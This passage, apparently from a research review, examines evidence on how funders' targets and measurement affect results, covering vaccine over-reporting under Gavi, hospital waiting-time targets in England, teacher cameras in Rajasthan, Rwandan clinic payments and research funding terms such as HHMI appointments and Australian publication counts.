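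*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official figures with independent surveys. Reported coverage had risen by 9 percent since Gavi's launch in 1999, according to the Kenyan newspaper Nation, but the surveys showed a rise of only 4.9 percent. The newspaper also said the study found that Gavi's payments led to over-reporting in two-thirds of the countries studied.

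A health ministry calculates vaccination coverage by adding up the doses that clinics report and dividing the total by the estimated number of infants in the country. Survey teams instead visit a sample of households and look at vaccination cards or ask the parents. Neither the families nor the interviewers are paid more if the figure is higher.

A gap between official and survey figures for vaccination coverage doesn't prove over-reporting, because the estimate of the number of infants may be wrong or parents may forget which vaccines their children received. Official records may also understate coverage. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* recounts that experts at the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF assumed from 2001 until 2005 that Ethiopia's records understated it by 14 percentage points. A gap that widens after payments begin is better evidence of over-reporting.

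In a hypothetical country with a million infants a year, clinics report 70 percent coverage before Gavi's payments begin, and a household survey finds 64 percent. Five years later, the clinics report 82 percent and the survey finds 69 percent. The original six-point gap may come from an old census, and it existed before anyone had a reason to exaggerate. But the gap is now 13 points, so seven of the 12 points of reported progress do not appear in the survey. At $20 a child, Gavi would pay $2.4 million for 120,000 additional vaccinations when only 50,000 had taken place.

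The extra seven points could still have a cause other than the payments, such as a census that becomes less accurate every year. A researcher could check this with measles vaccinations, if the same clinics record them in the same way but receive no payment for them. If the measles gap had widened by two points, only the other five of the seven points would be evidence that the payments had inflated the figures.

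Sandefur and Glassman (2015) also concluded in *The Political Economy of Bad Data* that governments had misreported vaccinations to donors. The Center for Global Development, an American research institute, summarised their estimate as a 5 percent overstatement of coverage across 41 African countries. Although that sounds much smaller than the discrepancy Lim and colleagues found, a small error in the level of coverage can make an increase look much larger, and Gavi paid for increases. If true coverage rises from 60 to 65 percent, a new 5 percent overstatement makes the five-point gain look like more than eight points.

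Sandefur and Glassman found a similar problem in primary schools, where official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates after governments replaced school fees with grants for each pupil. Here the schools gave their own governments misleading figures, so a ministry may pass a false number to a donor in good faith. The surveys cannot show whether anyone lied. Christopher Murray, who worked on the vaccination study with Lim, said in a statement carried by elEconomista that payments for performance create an incentive to over-report, "either intentionally or unintentionally".

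*Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys, which the payments could not inflate, to estimate the effect of Gavi's support on vaccination. It estimated that in eligible countries the support raised coverage with the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine by about eight percentage points and measles coverage by about 11. The margins of error are wide, and the estimates cover all of Gavi's support, not just the payment per child. But they give no sign that health workers neglected measles vaccination for the vaccine that earned money. Giving one vaccine may take little time away from giving the other, since a nurse can often give both on the same trip to a village.

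Gavi froze the payments soon after the 2008 study appeared (Development Today, *GAVI halts reward payments*, 2008). In a letter to The Lancet, *Measurement of immunisation coverage* (2009), Burton, Neil and colleagues at WHO and UNICEF agreed that countries should periodically check routine figures against surveys. *Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions* reports that routine figures and surveys still differed by more than 10 percent in 32 of the 73 eligible countries in 2011–2015. Poor record-keeping therefore probably explains much of the discrepancy, whatever a country stands to gain. Gavi later required applicants to carry out regular surveys and review their data annually.

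Vaccinations are among the easiest kinds of aid to count, yet researchers still needed household surveys to expose the exaggeration. When an advocacy group claims to have changed six ministers' minds, researchers have no record like a vaccination card to check. False reporting could therefore be common in such work even if researchers find little evidence of it.

### Forms that leave the work alone

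An organisation may also adopt the forms and targets a funder wants without changing what it does, which sociologists call decoupling. In *Obsessive Measurement Disorder or Pragmatic Bureaucracy?*, Alexius and Vähämäki (2024) looked for the disorder Natsios had described and found several examples of decoupling. They drew on about 80 interviews with people in public agencies, companies, charities and universities who managed aid projects wholly or partly funded by Swedish taxpayers.

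In one case, evaluators criticised a project of the Swedish Chemicals Agency and the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization because its many reported achievements did not match its logframe. The recipient organisation revised its targets. A respondent said "No, not really" when asked whether this had changed the work itself.

Another example is an anecdote from RFSU, a Swedish association for sex education that funds groups in Africa. One of these groups also took money from local religious organisations. When RFSU's controller arrived to evaluate the project, she saw a large poster that read "Abstinence!" She nodded towards it and asked the way to the ladies' room. When she came back, the group had replaced it with one recommending condoms.

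Alexius and Vähämäki sympathise with the group, which needed both funders to survive. But a funder who sees only the right poster doesn't know what the group tells the people it advises. Decoupling can hide a poor project just as effectively as it can protect a good one from a badly designed form.

Some staff instead describe results in terms a donor will recognise. An official at Kommunal, a Swedish union that supports unions in Africa, noticed that the African unions' reports left out major successes, such as a 25 percent pay rise and an agreement that let farm workers breastfeed during working hours, because local organisers took them for granted. She made sure the reports included them. An officer at the Chemicals Agency learned of a project's most exciting result only in conversation on a field trip, because local staff hadn't known he wanted to hear about it.

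### When staff soften the effects and when they add to them

Alexius and Vähämäki had expected people to feel more over-regulated the more rules they faced, but the interviews showed no clear pattern. Staff reacted differently to the same requirements, depending on how the funder introduced the requirements and whether staff could see the point of them. For example, a doctoral student in a Swedish-funded research programme resented monthly indicators at first but came to like them because each report involved presenting new work to other students, who gave feedback.

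According to the book, measurement is more likely to weaken performance when an organisation answers outside criticism by adding controls, or when its leaders plan no further than their own term of office. It is also more likely to do so when the organisation has many new employees, high turnover or no spare time, or has replaced people who know the local context with technical generalists. Inexperienced staff may add requirements because they are afraid of making a mistake. When Sida, Sweden's aid agency, gave its programme officers more freedom in 2017, some responded by making their own rules. One officer demanded a results matrix from Union to Union, a Swedish organisation that funds union projects abroad, although Sida's director-general had made it clear that officers should not.

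Grantees can also add to the measurement burden. A consultant told the researchers that partner organisations often insisted on more measurement than Sida wanted because they believed it was compulsory. A funder that simplifies its requirements may therefore see little change unless it also tells grantees plainly what they can stop doing.

Experienced staff were better at softening the effects of the demand for numbers, especially if they had worked on both sides of a grant, had time to visit projects and had managers who supported their judgement. The Kommunal official travelled for more than 100 days a year. Working this way is expensive, and many aid organisations also employ people whose only job is to get the reports and procedures right.

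Alexius and Vähämäki call people who bend rules sensibly "pragmatic bureaucrats" and recommend employing more of them. But their definition includes good judgement, so they were likely to find that such people are good for projects. Their evidence is mostly staff describing their own work, and they don't compare the results of projects where staff bent the rules with those where staff followed them. They also don't claim that their findings represent all aid workers. Among the San Francisco charities Horvath studied, decoupling was less common than volunteering extra information. Aid money often passes through several organisations in different countries, which may make it easier to satisfy a donor on paper.

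### How strong the evidence is

The evidence for false reporting is the strongest of the three, because surveys provide a second count and two research teams reached similar conclusions. But it comes from a scheme that paid for every additional child, and most foundation grants don't pay by the unit, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary grantees inflate their reports.

Bush provides strong evidence that the mix of projects changed, but only moderate evidence that donors' demands for numbers caused the change. The interviews show that decoupling happens, but not how often. It is hard to count because the paperwork looks in order when decoupling succeeds.

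Decoupling could also affect the evidence on project choice. Bush had to classify thousands of past projects from the available records. If some organisations learned to describe their usual work as "local governance" because donors liked the term, the share of measurable projects would rise in her data even though the work hadn't changed. Her fieldwork in Jordan and Tunisia makes it unlikely that relabelling explains the whole shift, but it can't show how much of the rise in the NED's measurable projects came from relabelling.

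## When have targets and measurement improved results?

Pressure to raise a number can lead people both to exaggerate their results and to improve them. Some governments overstated the vaccinations that Gavi paid them for, yet household surveys suggest that Gavi's support did raise coverage. To tell how much of a reported gain is real, researchers need both a comparison group that did not face the same pressure and figures from someone who does not benefit from a high number. Studies of village schools in India, hospitals in England and clinics in Rwanda nearly have both. They also help show how much it matters whether the indicator is close to the goal, whether staff can easily fake it, whether other work suffers, and whether conditions are predictable.

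### Cameras in village schools

In 2003 Seva Mandir, a charity that runs one-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan, found that 44 percent of its teachers were absent on a typical day. It had already tried reprimands and threats of dismissal. It then gave some teachers a camera with a tamper-proof date and time stamp, and told them to be photographed with their pupils at the start and end of each school day. It paid these teachers according to how many days the photographs showed them at work. The others still received the usual salary of 1,000 rupees a month, about $22.

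Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, report that the cameras cut teacher absence by 21 percentage points. *Monitoring Works*, an earlier version of the paper, reports absence of 42 percent in the comparison schools and 21 percent in the 57 of 113 schools randomly chosen to have cameras. Attendance was therefore 79 percent with cameras and 58 percent without, so pupils in the camera schools had a teacher on about a third more days. Unannounced visits to both groups measured actual attendance, so the result doesn't rest on the photographs alone.

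The children's test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile. Attendance alone would not have shown that children learned more, since a teacher could pose for both photographs and do nothing in between. Teachers had no financial reason to inflate the scores, because their pay depended on attendance and not on the tests.

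The scheme largely avoided the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because teachers have to be at school to teach anything, whether arithmetic or curiosity. The reward also increased the total amount of work. In the training team example, rewarding one activity was worthwhile once the team worked nearly 12 percent longer, and these teachers increased their days at work by much more than that.

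J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, points out in *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India* that Seva Mandir had more control over its schools than a government would have. A state school system might find it harder to dock teachers' pay. The experiment also doesn't show that teachers taught any better on the days they came.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

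Britain's National Health Service (NHS) provides free, tax-funded care, and for decades patients waited a long time for non-urgent operations. In 2000 the government in England announced that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for admission to hospital. It then lowered the limit in steps, to six months by the end of 2005. It also published a rating of zero to three stars for each hospital, based partly on waiting times. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror", managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs, and hospitals that did well gained more freedom.

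Scotland had the same health policy as England until 1999, when it gained control of its own health service. It kept a 12-month limit on waits but, unlike England, didn't publish each hospital's waiting times or threaten managers over them. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared how waiting times changed in the two countries between 1997 and 2004, so that anything that shortened waits in both would cancel out.

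The share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six months fell by six to nine percentage points more in England than in Scotland. The low end of that range is a fall of about 20 percent from the 1997 level. The equivalent falls were about 35 percent for waits over nine months and 60 percent for waits over a year. The researchers valued the time saved beyond six months at £58 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of the NHS budget, which they regard as a minimum because it ignores shorter waits.

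Scotland's published figures made the comparison harder because they left out patients who had postponed treatment or whom doctors considered a low priority, 28 percent of the people waiting in December 2002. Scotland appeared to meet its 12-month limit but would have missed it under English counting rules. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with three sets of data, and England improved more in all of them. One set came from hospital admission records, which neither government used to check the targets, so managers had less reason to falsify them. England's advantage shrank but did not disappear when the researchers allowed for staff numbers.

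*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) found that under a waiting-time target, the average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and by 55 days for a patient near the back of the queue. Nine-tenths of patients waited less. Non-urgent admissions rose by 11 percent relative to Scotland, where they were falling. A target may draw effort away from other patients, but the paper found no fall in emergency admissions and no sign that hospitals were discharging patients early. There was also no evidence that death rates had worsened, and by some measures the quality of care improved. Hospitals did take some patients off the list, temporarily or for good, though apparently without harm to their health.

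*Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales. The main difference between the two after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that missed their targets. According to Propper and colleagues, a comparison of the two countries by the same team also found that the English system reduced waits. This suggests that publishing targets without those consequences would have achieved less. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the targets from the effects of the publicity and the threats to managers' jobs.

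### What hospitals did to the figures

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) presents evidence of gaming under the same system. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but some services still managed only about 40 percent in 1999–2000. After it began to count towards star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent. Inspectors then found signs that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes. Services also defined life-threatening emergencies differently, with some putting fewer than 10 percent of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50 percent.

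Emergency departments had to treat and discharge or admit patients within four hours. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could meet the limit. Others cancelled operations or brought in extra staff for the weeks when officials measured performance. In 2004–05 hospitals reported meeting the limit for 96 percent of patients, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said their visit had taken four hours or less.

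The worst harm Bevan and Hood describe was to eye patients. One large hospital met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients, and probably more, lost their sight over two years. Propper and colleagues could not have detected this, because they checked only deaths and patients admitted to hospital. Their results make it unlikely that targets caused widespread harm to inpatients, but don't rule out serious harm in outpatient clinics.

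Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 hospital organisations and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Later work by Propper and colleagues partly resolves this doubt for non-urgent admissions, but not for ambulances. Bevan and Hood proposed keeping targets but adding independent audits of the data, visits by inspectors, and some uncertainty about when and how officials would measure performance, so that managers could not prepare.

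### Four hours in the emergency department

England's four-hour limit on time in emergency departments seems especially crude, since doctors are supposed to treat the sickest patients first. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) studied its effects in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, using hospital records from 2011 to 2013. They had no comparison group because every English hospital faced the limit. Instead, they plotted how long patients spent in the department, found a large spike at four hours, and estimated what the curve would have looked like without the limit.

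Gruber and colleagues estimate that the limit shortened the stays of affected patients by 19 minutes, or 8 percent. It also led doctors to order more tests and admit more patients to wards, where many received little further treatment. The researchers think these admissions were mostly made to meet the limit, and estimate that they raised government payments for inpatient care by roughly 5 percent. Yet 14 percent fewer of the affected patients died within 30 days, and 3 percent fewer died within a year.

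The extra admissions, rather than the shorter waits, might have saved those lives. To check, the researchers compared more and less seriously ill patients, because the limit shortened some groups' waits more than others' but affected their chances of admission about equally. They also compared days when the wards were full with days when they were not, because the limit's effect on admissions differed between those days but its effect on waits barely changed. The drop in deaths varied with how ill patients were but not with how full the wards were, which suggests that faster treatment was responsible.

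The method assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through were similar to other patients with comparable waits. The researchers found no difference in the characteristics they could observe, but if staff picked healthier patients in ways the records don't show, the estimate is too favourable. The result still complicates the account of Bevan and Hood, who treat a cluster of patients leaving just before the limit as a sign of gaming. Some of those patients did get treatment sooner, and the limit seems to have helped patients even though doctors bent some decisions to meet it.

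### Paying Rwandan clinics for each service

In 2006 Rwanda began to pay clinics for 14 services to mothers and children, on top of their normal budgets. *Effect on maternal and child health services in Rwanda of payment* (Basinga, Gertler and colleagues, 2011) compared 80 clinics that joined at once with 86 that joined about two years later. The later group received unconditional extra money equal to the average performance payment in the first group, so the study could separate the effect of the incentive from that of a bigger budget, which most earlier studies could not do.

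A clinic earned $4.59 for each birth it handled, $0.92 for each child who completed a course of vaccinations, and $0.09 for a woman's first check-up in pregnancy. Every three months a team from the district hospital visited unannounced and scored the clinic's quality from 0 to 1, using a standard checklist. The government multiplied the clinic's payment by that score, so a clinic that rushed its patients or kept a disorderly pharmacy would earn less for every service. A clinic with 20 births and a score of 0.8 would receive 20 × $4.59 × 0.8, or about $73, for those births.

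| Service | Payment | Effect compared with clinics given equal money |
|---|---|---|
| Birth in the clinic | $4.59 | Up 23% |
| Preventive visit, child under two | $0.18, plus $1.83 if staff referred a malnourished child to hospital | Up 56% |
| Preventive visit, child aged two to four | The same | Up 132% |
| At least four check-ups in pregnancy | $0.37 | No clear change |
| Full course of vaccinations | $0.92 | No clear change |

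The quality of pregnancy check-ups also improved, by 0.157 standard deviations. Basinga and colleagues observe that clinics improved most where the payment was high and success depended on their own staff. To get a woman to attend four check-ups, a nurse had to find her early in pregnancy and persuade her to keep coming back, and the $0.37 payment was apparently too small for clinics to consider this worthwhile. Vaccination was already rising because of a national campaign.

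False reporting was rare. Auditors made unannounced visits every three months to compare clinics' reports with their records. The health ministry also interviewed about 1,000 patients in 2008 and found that less than 5 percent of reporting was false. The researchers measured results with their own surveys of households and patients.

The study measured only some of the services that earned money, so it cannot show whether clinics neglected work outside the scheme. It also did not test whether fewer mothers or children died. The researchers assigned districts by coin toss, but the government then redrew the district boundaries, and eight districts had to switch groups. The two groups were still similar in most respects at the start.

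Later programmes elsewhere had less encouraging results. A 2022 World Bank review found that performance pay usually improved services compared with leaving clinics as they were, but that giving clinics the same amount of money without conditions mostly worked about as well. Rwanda, where performance pay did better than unconditional money, was therefore not typical.

### What the successes have in common

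| Case | Was the indicator close to the goal? | Could staff fake it cheaply? | Did unmeasured work suffer? | Was the environment predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' attendance | Fairly: no teaching happens without it | No: teacher and pupils had to appear twice a day | No sign of it; test scores rose | Yes |
| Waits for hospital admission | Yes: patients wanted shorter waits | Yes, by taking people off the list | Not for inpatients; eye patients at one hospital went blind | Mostly |
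| Four hours in emergency departments | Fairly: delay can be dangerous | Partly, by admitting patients to stop the clock | Deaths fell, but needless admissions cost money | Mostly: each day varies, but the task stays the same |
| Services in Rwandan clinics | Fairly, if the care is good | Not easily, because of audits and interviews | Nobody studied services outside the scheme | Mostly, despite other health reforms |

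In every case, almost everyone recognised that performance had been poor. Nearly half of the Indian teachers were absent, some English patients were waiting 18 months, and about two-thirds of Rwandan births took place outside a clinic. Staff could improve the measured figure by doing more of something useful, without giving up much else. Propper and colleagues suggest that targets may work best where people already agree that a service needs to improve. The team in the worked example had much less to gain because it already divided its time well.

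An indicator also has to track the goal in the place where it is used. Attendance was a good indicator in Rajasthan, where children learned more when their teacher came, but a poor one for USAID's training sessions in South African towns.

Staff also had a lot of control over the results, and they did similar work many times a year, so a few unlucky cases would not dominate the figures. Conditions were stable enough for a target set in January to still make sense in December. This fits Honig's finding that the ratings of tightly controlled aid agencies drop most in fragile countries, though none of these studies compared stable places with unstable ones.

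Safeguards against faking were less consistent. Hospital waiting times in England fell even though some hospitals manipulated their lists, so a target can do some good without such safeguards. But without an outside check, a funder cannot tell real improvements from false ones and may reward the organisations that cheat.

### Which hard-to-measure work meets these conditions

Some work that looks hard to measure meets several of the conditions under which targets have improved results. Only someone with medical training can judge a check-up in pregnancy, but Rwanda's clinical guidelines listed what a nurse should do, and inspectors could turn them into a checklist. Checklists could also be used to measure other expert work with settled standards, such as auditing a town's accounts. They would be much less useful in a new field where experts still disagree about what good work looks like.

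Targets can also suit work whose benefits come late, if other research has shown that the work produces those benefits, as it has for vaccines. They suit prevention when the same danger exists in many places, but not when the aim is to prevent a single event. For example, a government with a thousand dams can count inspections and have a second inspector repeat some of them without notice.

Only parts of institution-building meet the conditions. In the invented grant for training town officials, a funder could reasonably require mentors to spend a set number of days in each town and ask the towns to confirm it, especially if mentors had often failed to turn up. It would have less reason to set a target for the number of officials who change how they buy, because that depends on mayors and contractors. Advocacy fails most of the conditions, since opponents respond, governments fall, and a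 campaign may get only one chance at a law. A campaign group can still promise to publish its accounts on time and answer public consultations before they close.

Basic research also includes both work that is easy to measure and work that is not. An observatory can't promise what astronomers will discover, but it can promise that its telescope will work on 90 percent of clear nights, and those who have booked time on it will notice if it doesn't.

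## What happens to research funded against milestones or publication counts?

An astronomer can use her telescope to extend a survey that is sure to produce a paper, or to look for something that may not exist. The terms of her grant can influence that choice. Among kinds of work that are hard to measure, research has the best data on funding terms, because papers and their citation counts are public. A funder may count results, set a deadline for them and withdraw the money if they don't arrive. Funders usually combine these terms, so it is difficult to tell which one leads scientists to choose safer projects.

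### Why trying something new needs room to fail

In the multitask model, a reward does harm because part of the job isn't measured. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) showed that a reward can also do harm when the funder measures exactly what it wants but starts rewarding it too early.

In his model, someone works for two periods, each of which ends in success or failure. A familiar method succeeds with a known probability *p*. A new method looks worse at first, with an expected probability of *n*, but after one success its expected probability rises to *s*, which is higher than *p*. The worker can repeat the familiar method, which Manso calls exploitation, or try the new one and go back if it fails, which he calls exploration. Exploration produces at least as many successes on average if

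*n* ≥ *p* − *p*(*s* − *p*) / (1 + *s* − *p*)

The last term is the amount of early success worth giving up to find out whether the new method works.

Suppose a biologist has a two-year grant and a technique that gives a useful result in half of all years. She has an idea for another technique that will work either every year or never, and she thinks it has a 35 percent chance of working. Under the formula, the idea is worth trying if that chance is at least one in three. If she keeps the old technique, she can expect 1.0 useful results over the two years. If she tries the new one first and returns to the old one if it fails, she can expect 0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5, or 1.025.

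Now suppose the funder will end the grant if the first year produces nothing. The old technique gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 expected results and the new one gives 0.35 × 2 = 0.70, so a biologist who cares only about useful results will keep to the old technique. The effect in this example is modest, since she would still try the new technique if she put its chance of working above 37.5 percent. If losing the grant also harmed her as much as losing one useful result, for example because she had to close her laboratory, that threshold would rise to about 42 percent.

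Manso also worked out the cheapest way to pay a self-interested worker to try a new method when the employer sees the results but not the method used. The employer should pay nothing for an early success, because the familiar method is more likely to produce one. It should pay for success in the second period, whatever happened in the first. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, it may make sense to pay something for an early failure too, as a sign that the worker tried it. Payment for failure alone would attract people who do no work, so it has to come with the later reward.

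This scheme depends on the employer keeping a long-term promise. In Manso's model, a series of short contracts costs more and sometimes cannot get the worker to explore at all. The worker also needs to know how the first period went so he can drop a failing method. The threat of dismissal helps if the main danger is that the worker will do nothing, but hurts if the main danger is that he will stick to familiar methods. The model allows only two outcomes, and Manso notes that if a new method could produce a very large early success, it might be right to reward that too.

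Staff may not believe a promise to tolerate failure. Manso describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches. Its target failure rate was 30 percent, but only 10 percent of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to sell themselves to the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The bank's executives considered raising the target to 40 percent.

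### A test with lemonade stands

Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory on volunteers at a Harvard Business School laboratory in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*. Each volunteer ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing the location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sweetness and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager recommended selling strong green lemonade at a high price in the business district, and said he had never tried anywhere else. The most profitable strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade near the school. Volunteers who moved to the school had to change at least two other things before they matched the old manager's profits, so they risked some poor rounds first.

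The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different terms of pay, in an experimental currency worth a cent per franc.

| Terms of pay | Early rounds spent away from the business district | Volunteers who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after ten rounds if profits are under 800 francs | 47% | 45% |
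| The same threat, with 250 francs for anyone whose game ends early | 59% | 65% |

All the volunteers saw their profits after every round, so measurement alone can't explain the differences. They differed in how much their pay depended on those profits, and from what point in the game. Paying for profits from the start did about as much damage as threatening to end the game, although it involved no deadline.

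Volunteers on a fixed wage also lost no pay when they failed, but the fixed wage worked less well than paying for late profits. Only 55 percent of the volunteers on a fixed wage kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those who earned a share of the profits from the last ten rounds. This supports Manso's claim that tolerating early failure works best when combined with a reward for later success.

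The evidence on the 250-franc payment is weaker than the table suggests. The last column leaves out people whose games ended early, 18 percent of the volunteers under the threat alone and 27 percent of those who also had the payment to fall back on. When Ederer and Manso looked at everyone's location after ten rounds, the threat still clearly reduced success, but they could not be confident that the payment helped.

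They also point out that the harm from the threat depended on where they had set the threshold. Volunteers could earn the required 800 francs in ten rounds without exploring, so the safest way to stay in the game was to follow the old manager's advice. Researchers would have much less reason to stick to the usual method if nobody could reach the milestone with it.

Selling imaginary lemonade for an hour is very different from a career in science. The game had a better location to find, and most volunteers on the best terms found it, whereas a biologist may spend ten years on an idea that turns out to be wrong. Researchers from two universities in Shanghai and one in Singapore have registered a replication. The AEA RCT Registry lists it as *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, ongoing, with dates from March 2025 to April 2026. The replication covers the fixed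 wage, the share of all profits and the share of late profits, but not the threat to end the game, which is the part of the experiment most like a grant that a funder may cancel.

### Scientists on longer and shorter terms

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, proposed three projects to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American biomedical research. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it, and later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not had strong results in time. NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored the advice. The work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007.

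Capecchi succeeded on ordinary NIH terms, so the threat of losing a grant doesn't stop every scientist from taking a risk. But nobody has a list of the scientists who were advised to drop a risky project and did. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for the effect of funding terms by comparing NIH grantees with scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder.

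A standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years, and scientists who have little to show at the end will struggle to renew it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute usually appoints a scientist for five years, without tying the money to a project, and gives anyone it drops two more years of funding to wind down. Its investigators believe the first review depends more on whether they have started uncertain new projects than on what they have achieved. Azoulay and colleagues checked this and found that a stronger publication record improved a scientist's chances at the second review but not at the first. About 16 percent of investigators lost their appointment at the first review, and 28 percent of those who reached the second lost it then.

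The study compares 73 Howard Hughes investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes and still needed grants from other funders, especially NIH. The researchers chose prize winners because Howard Hughes picks people who are already doing very well, so a comparison with average NIH scientists would prove little. They estimated each person's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from facts such as career stage, type of laboratory, earlier NIH funding and number of highly cited papers, and excluded 49 people who had no reasonable counterpart in the other group. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Howard Hughes investigators. For example, a prize winner with a 50 percent chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10 percent chance. Finally, they compared how much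 each group's output changed after the appointments.

On this comparison, the appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent. The number among the most-cited 5 percent of papers rose by 55 percent, and the number among the most-cited 1 percent almost doubled. The investigators also changed direction more than the prize winners did, with about 10 percent less overlap between the subject keywords on their earlier and later papers.

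The investigators also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier paper. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the investigators took more risks, because a funder that merely picked rising stars should not see more failures. It isn't a very strong sign, because total output rose by a similar proportion. Although the two estimates come from different methods, any one paper may have been no more likely to fail than before.

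The two groups' output was about the same for the first three years after the appointments, and the investigators' output was higher only after four or five. A funder that compared results at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no advantage in the longer appointments.

Selection could still explain part of the difference. The investigators had been doing unusually well just before their appointments, and the jury may have spotted people who were about to branch out anyway. Comparing each scientist's output before and after appointment removes any fixed difference in talent, but not a change that would have happened anyway. Scientists couldn't nominate themselves, but the universities that nominate them can spot a rising scientist as well as a jury can.

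Money is another possible explanation. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives generous budgets, and its investigators published no more per dollar than NIH scientists did. A laboratory that can afford more experiments will have more successes and more failures even if it is no more willing to take risks. Azoulay and colleagues reply that their findings on the direction of research are less open to this objection. That seems right, although money also pays for the equipment and staff that a new subject needs.

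The investigators had long appointments, a lenient first review, freedom to change projects, detailed advice from eminent reviewers and more money. The study is fairly good evidence for the combined effect of these terms, but it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers also say they are not criticising NIH, because Howard Hughes appoints only exceptional scientists and it is unclear how easily anyone could extend its terms to many more.

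### What happened when Australia paid for papers

In the mid-1990s the Australian government began to divide some research money among universities by a formula that included the number of papers each published, with little regard for where the papers appeared. Many universities then passed the money on to the departments or individuals whose papers had earned it, according to Butler (2003).

In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Linda Butler reported that Australia's share of the papers in a major international index had risen by 25 percent in a decade. However, its citation ranking among 11 developed countries fell from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993. She concluded that the main cause of the increased share was a culture of evaluation that rewarded quantity and gave little attention to quality.

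The number of Australian academic papers grew fastest in the less prestigious journals. According to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*, it doubled between 1995 and 2000 in the quarter of journals with the lowest impact, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. It rose by 50 percent in the next quarter and by 20 percent in the top half.

Growth like this can raise a country's total citations while lowering its average per paper. The growth rates in the following table are Butler's, and the other figures are invented.

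| Journals | Papers in 1995 | Papers in 2000 | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Second quarter | 100 | 120 | 10 |
| Third quarter | 100 | 150 | 5 |
| Bottom quarter | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| All | 400 | 590 | 9.25 in 1995; 8.05 in 2000 |

Total citations rise by 28 percent, from 3,700 to 4,750, while the average per paper falls by 13 percent. Scientists in this example have written more good papers and many more minor ones. The formula did some harm if the minor papers took time away from better work, but the country probably gained if scientists had simply begun to write up results that they used to leave unpublished.

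Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, reject the claim that impact declined. They repeated the analysis over a longer period and found that Australia had increased both its share of research output and the quality of its research. They concluded that any effect the funding had on quality was positive. They also looked beyond total citations and, according to *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023), found that the average impact of each paper had risen.

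The two sides differ partly over when the policy began. Australia's fall from sixth to tenth place was complete by 1993, before the formula had distributed any money. An earlier report by Butler, summarised in Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, dated the decline to the second half of the 1980s. Given those dates, the formula can't have caused the fall, and it might deserve some credit for what came later. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019) recounts Butler's reply that universities had seen the policy coming and responded well before it formally started. If she is right, the policy may have caused some of the decline. National totals can't settle this, because they don't show when each university changed its behaviour. Butler also compared two universities that had adopted different ways of managing research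 in the late 1980s, which is a better approach, but the sample is very small.

The findings also depend on what Australia is compared with. Butler ranks it against other countries, so it can fall in the ranking even while its papers attract more citations, if other countries improve faster. Butler and Van den Besselaar and colleagues also disagree about how well a journal's impact indicates the quality of a paper. Butler rejected the idea that work in low-impact journals must be poor, and pointed out that Australians had also published more in high-impact journals, though the increase there was slower. Van den Besselaar and colleagues think citations are a fairly reliable guide to quality for groups as large as a country.

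Even a country's rising share of the world's papers can be misleading. *When social scientists disagree* (Martin, 2017) compares the Australian dispute with one in the 1980s about whether British science was in decline. In *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, Leydesdorff (2017) quotes Martin's account of a working party that had objected to Leydesdorff's method, "whole counting", which gives every country full credit for a paper with authors in several countries. With this method, nearly every country's share went up as international collaboration grew.

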